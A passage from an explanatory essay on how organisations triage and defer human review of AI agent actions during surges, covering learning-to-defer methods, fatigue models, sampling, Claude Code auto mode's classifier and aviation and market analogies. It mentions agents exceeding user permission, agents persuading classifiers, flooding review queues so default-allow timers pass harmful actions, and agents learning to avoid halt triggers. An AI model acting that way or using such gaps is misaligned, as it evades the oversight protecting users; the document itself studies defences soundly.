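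There is little direct evidence that selection helps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2025 study in which escalating only selected cases caught about 15% more than spreading human attention over all cases.

### Learning to defer

Engineers can train a system to find the sorting rules instead of writing them by hand. In the simplest method, the machine hands over any case in which its own confidence is low. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, trace this method to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. In 2018 David Madras and colleagues objected that it does not account for how well the person would do, and proposed "learning to defer", where "defer" means escalating a case rather than postponing it.

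A system makes the fewest errors if it escalates a case only when a person is more likely than the machine to get it right. If the machine's confidence about a blurred image is 60% and people get such images right only 55% of the time, the machine should keep the case. If its confidence about a contract is 90% and lawyers are right about such contracts 98% of the time, a lawyer should have it. A rule based only on the machine's confidence would escalate the image before the contract.

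When people are scarce, this rule fails because an expert who is more accurate than the machine on every case would receive every case. Alves and colleagues' method, DeCCaF, adds a limit on each expert's workload. One model estimates *m*, and another estimates *h* for each expert from that expert's past decisions. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, maximizing the sum of the probabilities of being right while keeping everyone within their limit. Training gives more weight to cases where an error would be more serious.

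Limited expert time should go to the cases where the expert improves most on the machine's accuracy, that is, where *h* − *m* is largest. Suppose an expert has time for one of two cases. On the first, the machine is right 60% of the time and the expert 95%. On the second, the machine is right 50% of the time and the expert 70%. The expert should take the first case, even though the machine is less sure about the second, because review raises the chance of a correct decision by 35 percentage points instead of 20.

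DeCCaF has two features that would help in a crisis. It applies workload limits when it assigns cases, not during training, so a manager can change them on the day half the team falls ill. The machine also learns from all the cases, including those it would normally pass to people. Some other methods let the machine specialise in the cases it keeps, but Alves and colleagues argue that this would leave it weakest on the cases it must take over when experts are absent.

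The test of DeCCaF used simulated experts in fraud detection. A program flagged suspicious bank-account applications from a set of a million, which were artificial but modelled on real ones. Nine simulated analysts and one classifier then divided the flagged applications between them. DeCCaF cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. It was clearly better than the alternatives in five of six scenarios and did about as well as random assignment in the other. However, the analysts decided about nine-tenths of the flagged cases, so the test involved little shortage of reviewers. The result is better evidence that DeCCaF matches cases to experts well than that it chooses the right cases for human review when people can see only one in five.

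Zhang and colleagues take account of fatigue as well. Their method, FALCON, maximises the number of right answers over a session of 100 or 200 cases while keeping the share that goes to a person within a set range. Each case it escalates makes the expert slightly worse at later ones, so it can save the expert for harder cases. They assume that an expert warms up briefly and then declines along an S-shaped curve. After *n* cases, the expert's accuracy is

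*b* + (*a* − *b*) / (1 + *e*^(*k*(*n* − *n*₀))),

where *a* is the peak, *b* the floor, *n*₀ the point halfway down and *k* the steepness of the fall. One of their example settings, applied to a session of 200 cases, has accuracy falling from 100% towards 70% and passing 85% after 75 cases.

The tests used real images, including colon tissue and everyday objects, but the experts were again simulated. Averaged over every way of dividing the work between person and machine, FALCON was right 0.9 to 3 percentage points more often than the best alternative, depending on the set of images. On everyday objects, when each method was trained on the same fatigue pattern it was tested on, FALCON led by 5 points with experts who tired quickly but only 0.8 points with experts who barely tired.

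So the practical gain depends on how fast people tire. The only check against human data used the 12-point decline from the test-set study. The much smaller changes in the English and Norwegian screening studies would put the gain near the low end. FALCON also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that people don't recover during a session.

### When fewer escalations catch more

Turan applied the idea of a reviewer who tires to coding agents. A guard that combined fixed rules with a language model gave each of 125 actions a risk score. Actions that scored below a threshold went ahead, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer. Turan had labelled 83 of the actions as dangerous, meaning that somebody should approve or block them.

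The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for the first *C* reviews. After that, the chance of stopping a dangerous action drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%:

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

Turan then varied the threshold to find the escalation rate that let the least danger through.

| Reviews before fatigue begins (*C*) | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
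|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything let more danger through in all three cases. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to real reviewers, so this is a result about a model. Much of it follows from the curve. If *C* is 25, a reviewer who sees all 125 actions reviews the last 60 at the 20% floor.

Escalating less helped only because the guard gave low scores more often to safe actions, and skipping those kept the reviewer fresher for the dangerous ones. If the guard could not tell safe actions from dangerous ones, the organisation would do better to escalate everything. On the same curve, a reviewer who saw a random 80 of the 125 actions would let through about 59% of the danger, including what the guard had allowed. A reviewer who saw all 125 in random order would let through about 52%, because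 even an exhausted reviewer stops one dangerous action in five.

The actions were also unusual, since two-thirds were dangerous and Turan had deliberately chosen hard ones. The curve also doesn't fit Anthropic's testers, whose catch rate was below Turan's floor even early in a session. Too many escalations could plausibly make a system less safe, but the 64% and 72% figures don't show where to set a threshold.

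### A threshold that moves with the queue

A fixed threshold also ignores how busy the reviewers are. Besanson argued that managers have to set escalation rules and staffing together, and the same is true from hour to hour within a shift. Wang and Rachev work out the threshold that minimises the combined cost of errors, reviewers' time and delay. A task should go to a person when

expected cost of a machine error ≥ cost of the review + cost of the delay to other tasks.

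In Wang and Rachev's example, a task with risk score *s* has an expected error cost of 50*s*², and a review costs 2. If reviewing one more task would delay nobody, the threshold for review is 0.2, because 50 × 0.2² = 2. If the queue is so long that one more task would impose a delay costing 6, the threshold rises to 0.4. If the AI then becomes less reliable and the expected error cost at each score doubles, these thresholds fall to about 0.14 and 0.28. A crisis may both lengthen the queue, which raises the threshold, and make the AI less reliable, which lowers it. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold falls overall only if the added cost of errors outweighs the added congestion.

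In one paper's simulation, a content-moderation service receives ten tasks a minute and has five reviewers, who can each handle 1.2 a minute. Together they can handle six a minute, although the paper gives 7.5, and both figures are too low for them to review every task.

| Escalation rule | Average number of tasks with reviewers or waiting | Severe errors | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 0.22 | 40.85% | 58.4 |
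| Adjusts to the queue | 5.78 | 4.65% | 27.0 |
| Adjusts to the queue and to the AI's reliability | 6.14 | 2.54% | 26.1 |

The fixed threshold is a weak baseline because it left the five reviewers idle about 96% of the time, with an average of 0.22 tasks between them. The two rules that take the queue into account allow a fairer comparison. Knowing when the AI had become unreliable cut severe errors by almost half at nearly the same cost. But the simulated system learned of each change immediately, and its reviewers never made mistakes. In a real crisis, someone would first have to notice that the AI had become less reliable.

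A rising threshold lets riskier actions through unexamined when the team is busiest, much as rubber-stamping does. It is still better than rubber-stamping, because only the actions with the lowest risk scores go unexamined, and the organisation has a record of which ones they were.

### What a random sample can do

Unlike these methods, random sampling doesn't require anyone to estimate risk or skill. Suppose an agent proposes 500 actions, 2% of them are harmful, and reviewers check 50 at random. The chance that all 50 are harmless is about 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so the reviewers have about a 64% chance of finding at least one harmful action. But on average the sample contains only one of the ten harmful actions, so they prevent about a tenth of the harm. If reviewers recognize only 90% of the harmful actions they check, their chance of finding at least one falls to about 60%, and the share of harm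 they prevent falls to about 9%.

Sampling therefore detects a failing system better than it prevents harm. After four batches of 500, reviewers have a 98% chance of having found at least one harmful action, but they still stop only a tenth of the harmful actions.

Suppose the share of the agent's actions that are harmful jumps from 2% to 10%. A manager who investigates whenever a sample of 50 contains four or more harmful actions would have a false alarm in about 2% of ordinary batches. The manager would have a 75% chance of noticing the change in the first bad batch and a 94% chance of noticing it by the second. Those two batches contain about 100 harmful actions, of which about 90 would take effect. Noticing the change prevents harm in later batches if the manager then pauses the agent.

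Rare harms are much harder to find. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful action, a team has to check roughly 3/*p* actions, where *p* is the harmful share. That is 150 actions if 2% are harmful, but 3,000 if 0.1% are. If a sample of 50 contains no harmful actions, the team can be 95% confident only that the harmful share is below about 6%. Sampling is a poor defence against a rare catastrophe, so a person should review actions that could cause one, whether or not they are sampled.

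A team can combine sampling with sorting. Our ten reviewers could spend 100 of their 120 hourly reviews on the proposals with the highest scores and 20 on a random sample of the other 500. In an eight-hour shift, they would check 160 lower-scoring proposals. If 2% of all the lower-scoring proposals were harmful, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one. If only 0.3% were harmful, the chance would be 38%.

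Without such a sample, reviewers see only what the system flags, and nobody learns what it misses. Alves and colleagues suggest giving each expert some randomly selected cases so that the experts can be compared fairly, because a system that sends the hardest cases to the best expert will make that expert's record look bad.

### Reviewing plans and setting rules

Reviewers could also examine larger units than single actions, such as plans. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single permission requests. A plan can cover many commands, though, so for long tasks users may object no more often to plans than to the same work presented one command at a time. If users had an independent 3% chance of rejecting each command, they would reject at least one command in 39% of 16-command tasks.

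The clearer advantage is a lighter workload. Suppose the 600 commands in an hour of the surge belong to 40 plans of 15 commands each. At ten minutes a plan, reviewing all 40 takes 400 of the team's 600 minutes. Reviewers also see what each command is for, and can object before the agent starts work.

A reviewer who approves a plan can't see what the agent will decide later. "Clean up old branches" is a reasonable plan, but an agent carrying it out might delete branches that colleagues share. Someone or something still has to compare each command with what the reviewer approved.

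People could instead set rules for whole categories of action in advance. Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional background in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on a model to review them, and the third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

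The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group that used them blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% for the group asked to approve each action and about 54% for the model. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules.

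The three arrangements differed in several ways, so the reason these people approved more is unclear. The experiment also did not involve an emergency. But it suggests that rules save little human judgment if the people writing them mostly avoid committing to a decision. A crisis plan that refers every category of decision to the duty manager would have the same weakness.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

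If people examine only some of the actions, a machine can check the rest. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a check, as do commands that the user has specifically allowed. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can inspect and reverse them later. A classifier, also a Claude model, checks everything else, including most system commands and anything that reaches outside the project.

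The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter answers only yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning before it decides. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations to keep the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision, and found that restoring them made the classifier worse at spotting unrequested actions.

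In March 2026 Anthropic published results for three sets of actions:

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unrequested dangerous actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 artificial ones) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The classifier missed 17% of a set of 52 dangerous actions, though with so few examples the true rate could easily be several points higher or lower. Usually it had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

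When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is present. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless commands to reach 20 blocks through false alarms alone, so a return to the user probably means that something is wrong or that the task needs a forbidden action. Leaking data belongs to a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, so a user who wants such an action has to run it personally or leave auto mode.

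If these rates held in our surge, the classifier would flag about seven of the 600 proposals each hour: five of the six harmful ones and two sound ones. Ten reviewers could spend more than an hour on each. About one harmful action an hour would get through, compared with 1.7 under the sort described earlier. Machine checks could therefore relieve an overloaded team far more than extra staff could.

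Anthropic also studied real use in May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who allow it to use their data, and had a model grade how harmful each session was and whether the user had asked for the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

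This is better evidence than a laboratory test in one respect, because the work was real. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different habits or tasks. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report the share of sessions flagged in each mode. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode ones, serious unrequested harm would occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, so auto mode would be slightly worse.

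Manual approval also often involved little human review. By June, half of active command-line users had created a rule that let some system commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. The comparison is therefore with permission prompts as people use them, not with careful review. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

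### Risk scores in unfamiliar conditions

Critics can object that triage depends on risk scores, which are least reliable in a crisis. The scores are based on past cases, and a crisis brings events that were rare or absent among them. In our example, suppose the crisis reduces the share of harmful proposals that the sort sends to reviewers from 80% to 30%. The team then stops 27% of the harmful proposals, fewer than the 37% it would stop by glancing at every proposal. It would not know this unless it had also been checking a random sample.

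Triage can rely partly on features of the action that do not depend on the system's confidence. Deleting the only copy of a database is irreversible, and a payment to a new account leaves the organisation, whether or not the AI is confused. This works where dangerous actions are a minority. Sorting the targets in Iran by stakes would not have helped, because every air strike is irreversible, so commanders needed another criterion, such as the age of the intelligence.

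An organisation can also lower its escalation threshold as soon as a sample shows that the scores are failing, as Wang and Rachev's rule does when the AI becomes less reliable. Reviewers may not have time for the extra cases, though, and better sorting cannot make up for having too few reviewers.

### Errors that two models share

A machine check has another weakness, because the checking model may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for language models that judge which of two answers is better. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, they provide about as much information as

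*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. For a group of ten, built from five small models with two styles of instruction each, *ρ* was 0.21 and the result was 3.5. Three leading models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only about 1.4 independent judges.

Those three models made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Suppose two models are each wrong on 8% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64% of cases, and the second model would catch 92% of the first one's errors. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong on 4.9% of cases, and the second model catches only 38% of the first one's errors.

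*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, which suggests buying the checker from a different company. Hossain and colleagues give less reason to expect this to help, since they found that errors on the same test were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as between Google's Gemini models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and models built to make decisions also make errors in the same places. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes by the human raters, who disagreed on some of the cases.

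A weaker checker can catch more errors than a stronger one if it errs on different cases, but it may also raise more false alarms than reviewers can examine. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small models that anyone can download, which were right about 66% of the time. On those figures, a small model would catch about 55% of a leading model's errors, while another leading model would catch 38%. But the small model would also wrongly object to about 30% of all cases, compared with 3% for the leading one. At 600 decisions an hour, that means over 180 false alarms instead of 18, and our ten reviewers can examine only 120 cases in that time.

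These figures come from comparing written answers and may not carry over exactly to blocking dangerous commands. Auto mode may well have a similar problem, though, because a Claude model checks a Claude agent. In the misses Anthropic describes, the classifier read too much permission into the user's words, which looks like the same mistake the agent had made.

People's mistakes are also correlated with the machine's. In Anthropic's tester experiment, testers stopped 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. Some commands are probably harder for both people and models to recognise as dangerous.

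One way to reduce shared errors is to change what the checker sees. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) finds that the information a judging model receives matters more than the choice of model. In one example, a judge accepted an answer until it also saw the three passages the answer should have been based on. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks, the classifier missed 12% of them. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate on those attacks fell to 7%.

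Having the models do the work in different ways also helps a little. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) examines models that turn a description of a program into precise logical requirements. When two attempts were both wrong, they had the same wrong answer 25% of the time if they were written in the same formal language and 22% if they were written in different ones. On a second set of problems, the rate fell from 10% to 6%.

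Fixed rules avoid the problem more completely because they don't involve a model's judgment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a few lines of ordinary code can establish that an agent wrote outside its permitted folder or lacked a required approval. These checks work the same way during a crisis. But they can't determine whether a permitted command is what the user wanted, the question auto mode most often got wrong.

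## Deferral: what happens to a decision nobody has time to review

Sorting and machine checks reduce the number of proposals that need a person, but in a large enough surge reviewers still won't get to them all. An organisation can refuse a proposal that nobody reviews in time (default-deny), let it take effect (default-allow), keep it waiting (deferral), or replace it with a smaller step that people can reverse. Deferral needs default-deny or default-allow as a fallback, because few actions stay useful indefinitely. If managers never choose a fallback, the outcome depends on what the software happens to do when time runs out.

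An agent can often take a smaller step while a decision waits for review. If it wants to delete old files, it can move them to an archive for 30 days, and if it wants to update 1,000 servers, it can start with one. Both steps give reviewers more time, and updating one server also lets them see whether the update breaks anything. But some actions, such as firing a missile, have no smaller step, and someone still has to decide what to do with the archived files within 30 days.

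### The reversibility window

The reversibility window is the time in which people can undo an action before doing so becomes harder or more expensive. For example, a company might be able to cancel a purchase for free until the supplier ships the goods an hour later. If a reviewer objects the next day, the company may have to pay for the return, or may not recover the money at all.

In SARC, a design for controlling AI agents, Besanson compares this window with the average wait for a reviewer, calculated from queueing formulas. If the wait is longer than the window, review is too slow, however carefully the reviewers work. The organisation then has to add reviewers, change the rule for escalating actions, block that type of action, or refuse whatever nobody can review in time (default-deny). Blocking is stricter than default-deny because it applies even when a reviewer is free. Besanson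 rules out allowing unreviewed actions by default, because that would switch the safeguard off whenever reviewers were busiest.

Besanson suggests tightening the escalation rule so that the system escalates earlier, which gives reviewers a head start. But a tighter rule also sends them more cases, which hurts a team that is already overloaded. Telling the agent about the limits while it is planning can reduce escalations, because it then proposes fewer actions that require approval. Besanson expects that halving escalations this way would help an overloaded team more than extra staff would.

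The main example in SARC is an agent that buys supplies for a company. The software holds any order of €50,000 or more and alerts the procurement managers, who can approve, change or refuse it. If nobody answers within 10 minutes, the software refuses the order and ends the agent's run so that the agent cannot submit it again. Outside office hours, the order goes to a manager on call, and the software refuses it if nobody is available.

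Besanson's simulation tests the rule on a fairly quiet day rather than in a surge. Two managers review these orders, taking an average of six minutes over each, so together they can review 20 an hour. In the simulation they were busy about 42% of the time, which gives an average wait of 77 seconds under the Erlang-C formula. If no orders timed out, the average wait would reach 600 seconds at 79% utilisation, when about 16 orders arrive in an hour instead of eight.

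In a surge, the timer could waste the managers' work, because the 600 seconds include the time a manager spends reading. Suppose 60 large orders arrive in an hour at regular intervals, every review takes six minutes, and the managers always take the oldest order. Before long, each order reaches a manager about eight minutes after it arrived, and the software refuses it two minutes later, before the manager has finished. The managers are busy the whole time and approve nothing, although they had time to review 20 orders. Stopping the timer when a manager opens an order would prevent this, and so would taking the newest orders first.

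The example also uses one number for two different limits: how long the company can cancel an order already sent to the supplier, and how long a purchase remains useful while the software holds the order back. Office chairs may be useful for weeks, so refusing an order for them after ten minutes, when it has not been sent, would give up a good purchase for no gain in safety. Besanson allows four hours for orders from new suppliers, and lets those that arrive at night wait if a manager will be back in time.

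### Whether an action is worth holding

Holding an action costs something, and the benefit depends on whether the reviewer would catch a mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the action is harmful, *c* the catch rate, *L* the loss if a harmful action takes effect, *D* the cost of an hour's delay and *W* the wait in hours. Holding the action for review is better than allowing it at once if

*pcL* > *DW*.

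Suppose a fault costs a company $2,000 an hour, and an AI agent proposes a repair with a 1% chance of destroying data worth $1 million. A reviewer who would catch 80% of such mistakes is free in two hours. Review prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.8 × $1 million, or $8,000, and the delay costs $4,000. The company should hold the repair for review, and would break even at a wait of four hours.

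A surge then raises the wait to ten hours, and the tired reviewer's catch rate falls to 20%. Review now prevents an expected loss of $2,000, while the delay costs $20,000, so on this test the company should stop holding the repair for review.

That does not mean it should allow the repair, because the test compares only those two options. Suppose an engineer could fix the fault by hand in four hours, or could spend one hour copying most of the data so that a mistake would cost only $100,000. The total expected cost, including delay and any remaining risk, is then:

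| Choice | Ordinary day | Surge |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the repair at once | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Hold it for review | $6,000 | $28,000 |
| Refuse it and fix the fault by hand | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Copy the data, then allow the repair | $3,000 | $3,000 |

In the surge, refusing the repair costs less than allowing it, and copying the data costs even less. If no copy were possible and the manual fix took more than five hours, allowing the repair would be cheapest. The comparison also assumes the AI is as reliable in the surge as before. If unfamiliar conditions raise the chance of harm from 1% to 3%, allowing the repair costs $30,000, while refusing it still costs $8,000.

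The ten-hour wait applies only to a proposal that joins the back of the queue. A team that sorts by risk would move a proposal with $1 million at stake to the front. If a rested reviewer could look at it within the hour, holding it would again be the better choice.

The test also leaves out that, under default-allow, an attacker can get an action through by flooding the queue with harmless proposals and waiting for the timer to expire. A malfunctioning agent could do the same by accident. Under default-deny, flooding the queue blocks useful work, which can also be serious, but it does not get a harmful action approved.

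### Keeping aircraft on the ground

Air traffic control limits work before it reaches controllers, who each handle a section of airspace called a sector. The Federal Aviation Administration, which runs American air traffic control, sets a traffic level for each sector from a model of controllers' workload, according to its *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*. Staff lower the level when storms or equipment failures reduce what the sector can handle. Software compares the level with the traffic expected at least an hour ahead, and preferably 1.5 to 2.5 hours ahead, and raises an alert if the forecast exceeds it.

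Traffic managers can hold aircraft at their departure airports. FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management* describes the ground delay programme, in which each flight gets a landing slot and its departure time is the slot minus the flying time. If fog cuts an airport's landings from 60 an hour to 30, the slots are two minutes apart. When 60 flights are due between noon and one o'clock, the one due at 12:40 lands at 13:20, so it leaves 40 minutes late. A similar programme covers crowded regions of airspace. In a ground stop, which usually comes with little or no warning, every aircraft that meets a given criterion must stay on the ground.

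Deferral does not create more capacity. *From Flow Control to Air Traffic Flow Management*, by Kraus and Hubbard, reports that in 1969 the FAA began holding New York-bound aircraft on the ground whenever it forecast delays of more than an hour. Total delays barely changed, but the time aircraft spent circling fell to an hour or less, which relieved congestion for flights passing through the area. Waiting on the ground was also safer and used less fuel.

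AI agents can also wait more safely at some points in a task than at others. Stopping before a database move does no harm, but stopping halfway may leave the database unusable. In 1949 an American aviation official, Delos Rentzel, wanted every aircraft to have a reserved landing time before it took off, because jets carried too little fuel to circle for long. An organisation could similarly reserve a reviewer's time before an agent begins a task that will need approval.

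Reservations work only if agents keep to their plans. French air traffic managers call it an "over-delivery" when a sector receives at least 10% more traffic than its declared capacity. The French civil aviation authority (DGAC, 2018) traced these events to flights that departed outside their slots or flew at a different height or on a different route than they had filed. An agent that unexpectedly needs ten approvals instead of two would overload its reviewers in the same way.

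The hardest test of flow control came on 3 August 1981, when about 11,400 of America's 17,272 controllers went on strike. The FAA halved peak-hour flights at 22 major airports and limited national traffic to about 75% of normal, according to Time's *The Skies Grow Friendlier*. The National Transportation Safety Board surveyed 45 facilities, interviewed about 220 controllers and supervisors, and concluded in *Air Traffic Control System* that the FAA had not compromised any basic procedure to keep the system running. *Impact of Air Traffic Controllers' Strike on the Safety of National Airspace*, a study for the FAA, found fewer reported controller errors per flight after the strike than before it.

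This is unusually good evidence that an organisation can lose most of its trained people without becoming less accurate if it also cuts their work, but it has limits. Two-thirds of the controllers left while traffic fell by only about a quarter, so substitutes and longer hours must have made up much of the difference. NTSB (1981) treated fatigue and stress among those who remained as a major issue. The error counts also depended on people reporting errors, which busy staff may have done less often. Meanwhile, the airlines lost nearly $30 million a day.

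The FAA used a similar limit in November 2025, when a government shutdown had left controllers working without pay. The FAA's *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025) required airlines to cut their daytime domestic flights at 40 busy airports by 4%, rising in steps to 10% within a week. It also let short-staffed facilities drop optional services, such as help with practice approaches and parachute flights. As staffing recovered, the agency held the cuts at 6% instead of raising them to 10%, and then reduced them to 3%, according to the FAA's *Cancellation of Emergency Order* (2025).

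Reports of staff shortages fell from 81 on 8 November to one on 16 November, the day FAA (2025) announced the end of the order. The shutdown had ended in the meantime and controllers had returned to work, so the fall does not show that the cuts helped. The agency also received reports that some airlines had not complied, despite fines of up to $75,000 a flight. A company that runs its own AI agents should find it easier to enforce a limit.

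### Trading halts

A stock market halt stops everyone from trading at once, and it is triggered by falling prices rather than by anyone's workload. The SEC, which regulates American markets, describes three triggers. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The first two halts can each happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m.

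According to NYSE, investors can use the 15-minute trading halt to analyse the situation, and an auction then sets new prices. The exchange says the current version of the rule was first used on 9 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. Trading was halted three more times by 18 March.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how well the trading halts worked. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, from the exchanges' own trade group, the World Federation of Exchanges, reports a favourable result. According to Investment Executive's account of the research, returns stabilised and selling pressure eased on average after trading resumed, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which makes trading more expensive. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also finds wider gaps, along with bigger price swings just after reopening,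 but it finds more buying of the shares that had fallen furthest and concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market. Four halts within ten days of one crisis are a small sample, and prices might have steadied without them.

The right trigger for a halt is hard to set in advance. In May 2010, a rapid fall in American share prices temporarily erased about $1 trillion in value, but the fall was too small to halt trading under the rules of the time. Regulators later lowered the thresholds.

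A short halt to AI agents would give reviewers time to think but would let them clear few proposals. The team of ten can examine only 30 in a quarter of an hour, though that may be enough to discover that hundreds of proposals share one cause. A longer halt also helps a team catch up. In the earlier surge, the backlog reached 1,440 and took 36 hours to clear because 80 new proposals arrived every hour. If the agents had stopped completely, the same team could have cleared it in 12 hours.

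*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends trading halts and a compulsory delay before each transaction in markets where agents from many companies trade. If one insurer cuts its price slightly, thousands of shopping agents might switch to it at once, and the insurer's response could set off another wave. Applying the rule to the whole market also keeps any company from losing customers by being the only one to pause.

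The same guidance suggests keeping some triggers secret so that agents cannot learn to avoid them. Stock markets publish theirs, which lets everyone plan but may encourage investors to sell just before a halt. Besanson's purchasing agent instead slows down gradually. Once the company has spent €475,000 in 24 hours, the software adds a pause. The pause grows with the excess, from about three seconds at €50,000 over the threshold to a maximum of about two and a half minutes. A gradual limit gives nobody a reason to rush to act before a cutoff, though pauses this short would do little for a team hours behind.

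### Rules agreed before the crisis

FAA's *World* (1981), the agency's magazine, reports that when the 1981 strike began, the FAA had contingency plans ready for the national flow control centre to carry out. People who write such plans beforehand have time to examine them, but reviewers in a surge may not.

A standing authorisation allows a defined action in defined circumstances without a new approval each time. A public defibrillator, for example, analyses a patient's heart rhythm and permits a shock only if it detects a rhythm that a shock can treat. No doctor has to approve the shock, because experts tested the device in advance. By common estimates, each minute without a shock lowers the chance of survival by 7 to 10%, so waiting for a doctor would often be fatal.

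An authorisation like this is easiest to defend when a machine can measure the condition reliably and a mistake does limited harm. A company might let an AI agent disconnect a server for up to an hour if the server starts sending customer records to an unknown address. Permission to "do whatever is needed to restore service" would be far too broad, since nobody could have examined the actions it covers. The Israeli army's reported approval of Lavender's lists amounted to a standing authorisation for irreversible strikes, even though the army's own sample had contained errors.

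Emergency powers for AI should also expire. Suppose managers let agents act without sign-off during a surge, on condition that people review every action afterwards and can reverse it for 24 hours. At the rates in the earlier surge, 960 actions would go ahead unreviewed in two hours. The team can do 40 extra reviews an hour on an ordinary day, so it would need 24 hours to review them all. The power should lapse after two hours, because if it lasted longer, the team would reach some actions too late to reverse them.

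An expiry date means little if renewal is automatic. American national emergencies end after a year unless the president extends them, and presidents have extended the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. The SEC approved the current trading halts as a time-limited pilot, which it also extended. By contrast, the FAA's 2025 order had no end date and lasted ten days. Airlines lost money on every cancelled flight, so they had a reason to want the order lifted. A power that lets agents act without sign-off saves people work, so few of them will press to end it. Whoever renews it should therefore have to show that the surge continues, and preferably should not manage the team that benefits.

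Reviews after a crisis can also improve the rules for the next one. The FAA requires its facilities to log the most serious traffic alerts, keep the records for 45 days and analyse the effect of action "taken or not taken". If the same sector keeps producing alerts, the facility has to look for a lasting remedy, such as redrawing the sector. A review of AI decisions should likewise count the harm done by default-deny, which reviewers will miss if they study only the actions that went ahead.

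These lessons can take a long time to learn. The SEC's staff asked in September 2020 for a study of that March's trading halts, and the exchanges submitted the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) in March 2021, a year after the halts. That delay is acceptable for revising a rule, but a mistaken action needs to be reversed much sooner.

### When refusing or waiting can kill

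In air defence, medicine and disaster relief, people may die because a safeguard blocked or delayed an action. Suppose an AI system proposes an urgent drug for each of 100 patients. The drug would save ten who would otherwise die if it were given at once, but two of the proposals are mistakes that would kill the patient. A doctor reviewing the proposals would catch 80% of the mistakes, saving 1.6 lives on average. If one of those ten patients dies for every ten minutes of delay, review saves lives overall only if it takes less than 16 minutes.

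If a surge raises the wait to an hour, review loses six lives and saves 1.6. Refusing every proposal is worse, because it fails to save ten people in order to prevent two deaths. On these invented numbers, a hospital with no doctor free should allow the drug without review, and a general rule of default-deny would be a serious mistake.

The conclusion depends on the AI's error rate. If more than ten of the 100 proposals were fatal mistakes, refusing them all would save more lives than allowing them all. A new disease or a damaged data feed could raise the error rate that far, so the hospital would need recent checks on the AI's accuracy before it could justify allowing unreviewed proposals by default.

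What separates these cases from the purchasing agent is what happens if nobody acts. An order for chairs can go unplaced without much harm, but a patient in cardiac arrest or a town in the path of a flood is already in danger, and refusal leaves them there. Whether people can undo the action matters as well:

| | People can undo the action | Nobody can undo the action |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting does little harm | Hold it, then refuse it if nobody is free (a large purchase) | Refuse it by default (deleting the only copy of a database) |
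| Waiting does serious harm | Allow it within limits and review it soon afterwards (disconnecting a hacked server) | Neither default is safe (firing at an apparent missile) |

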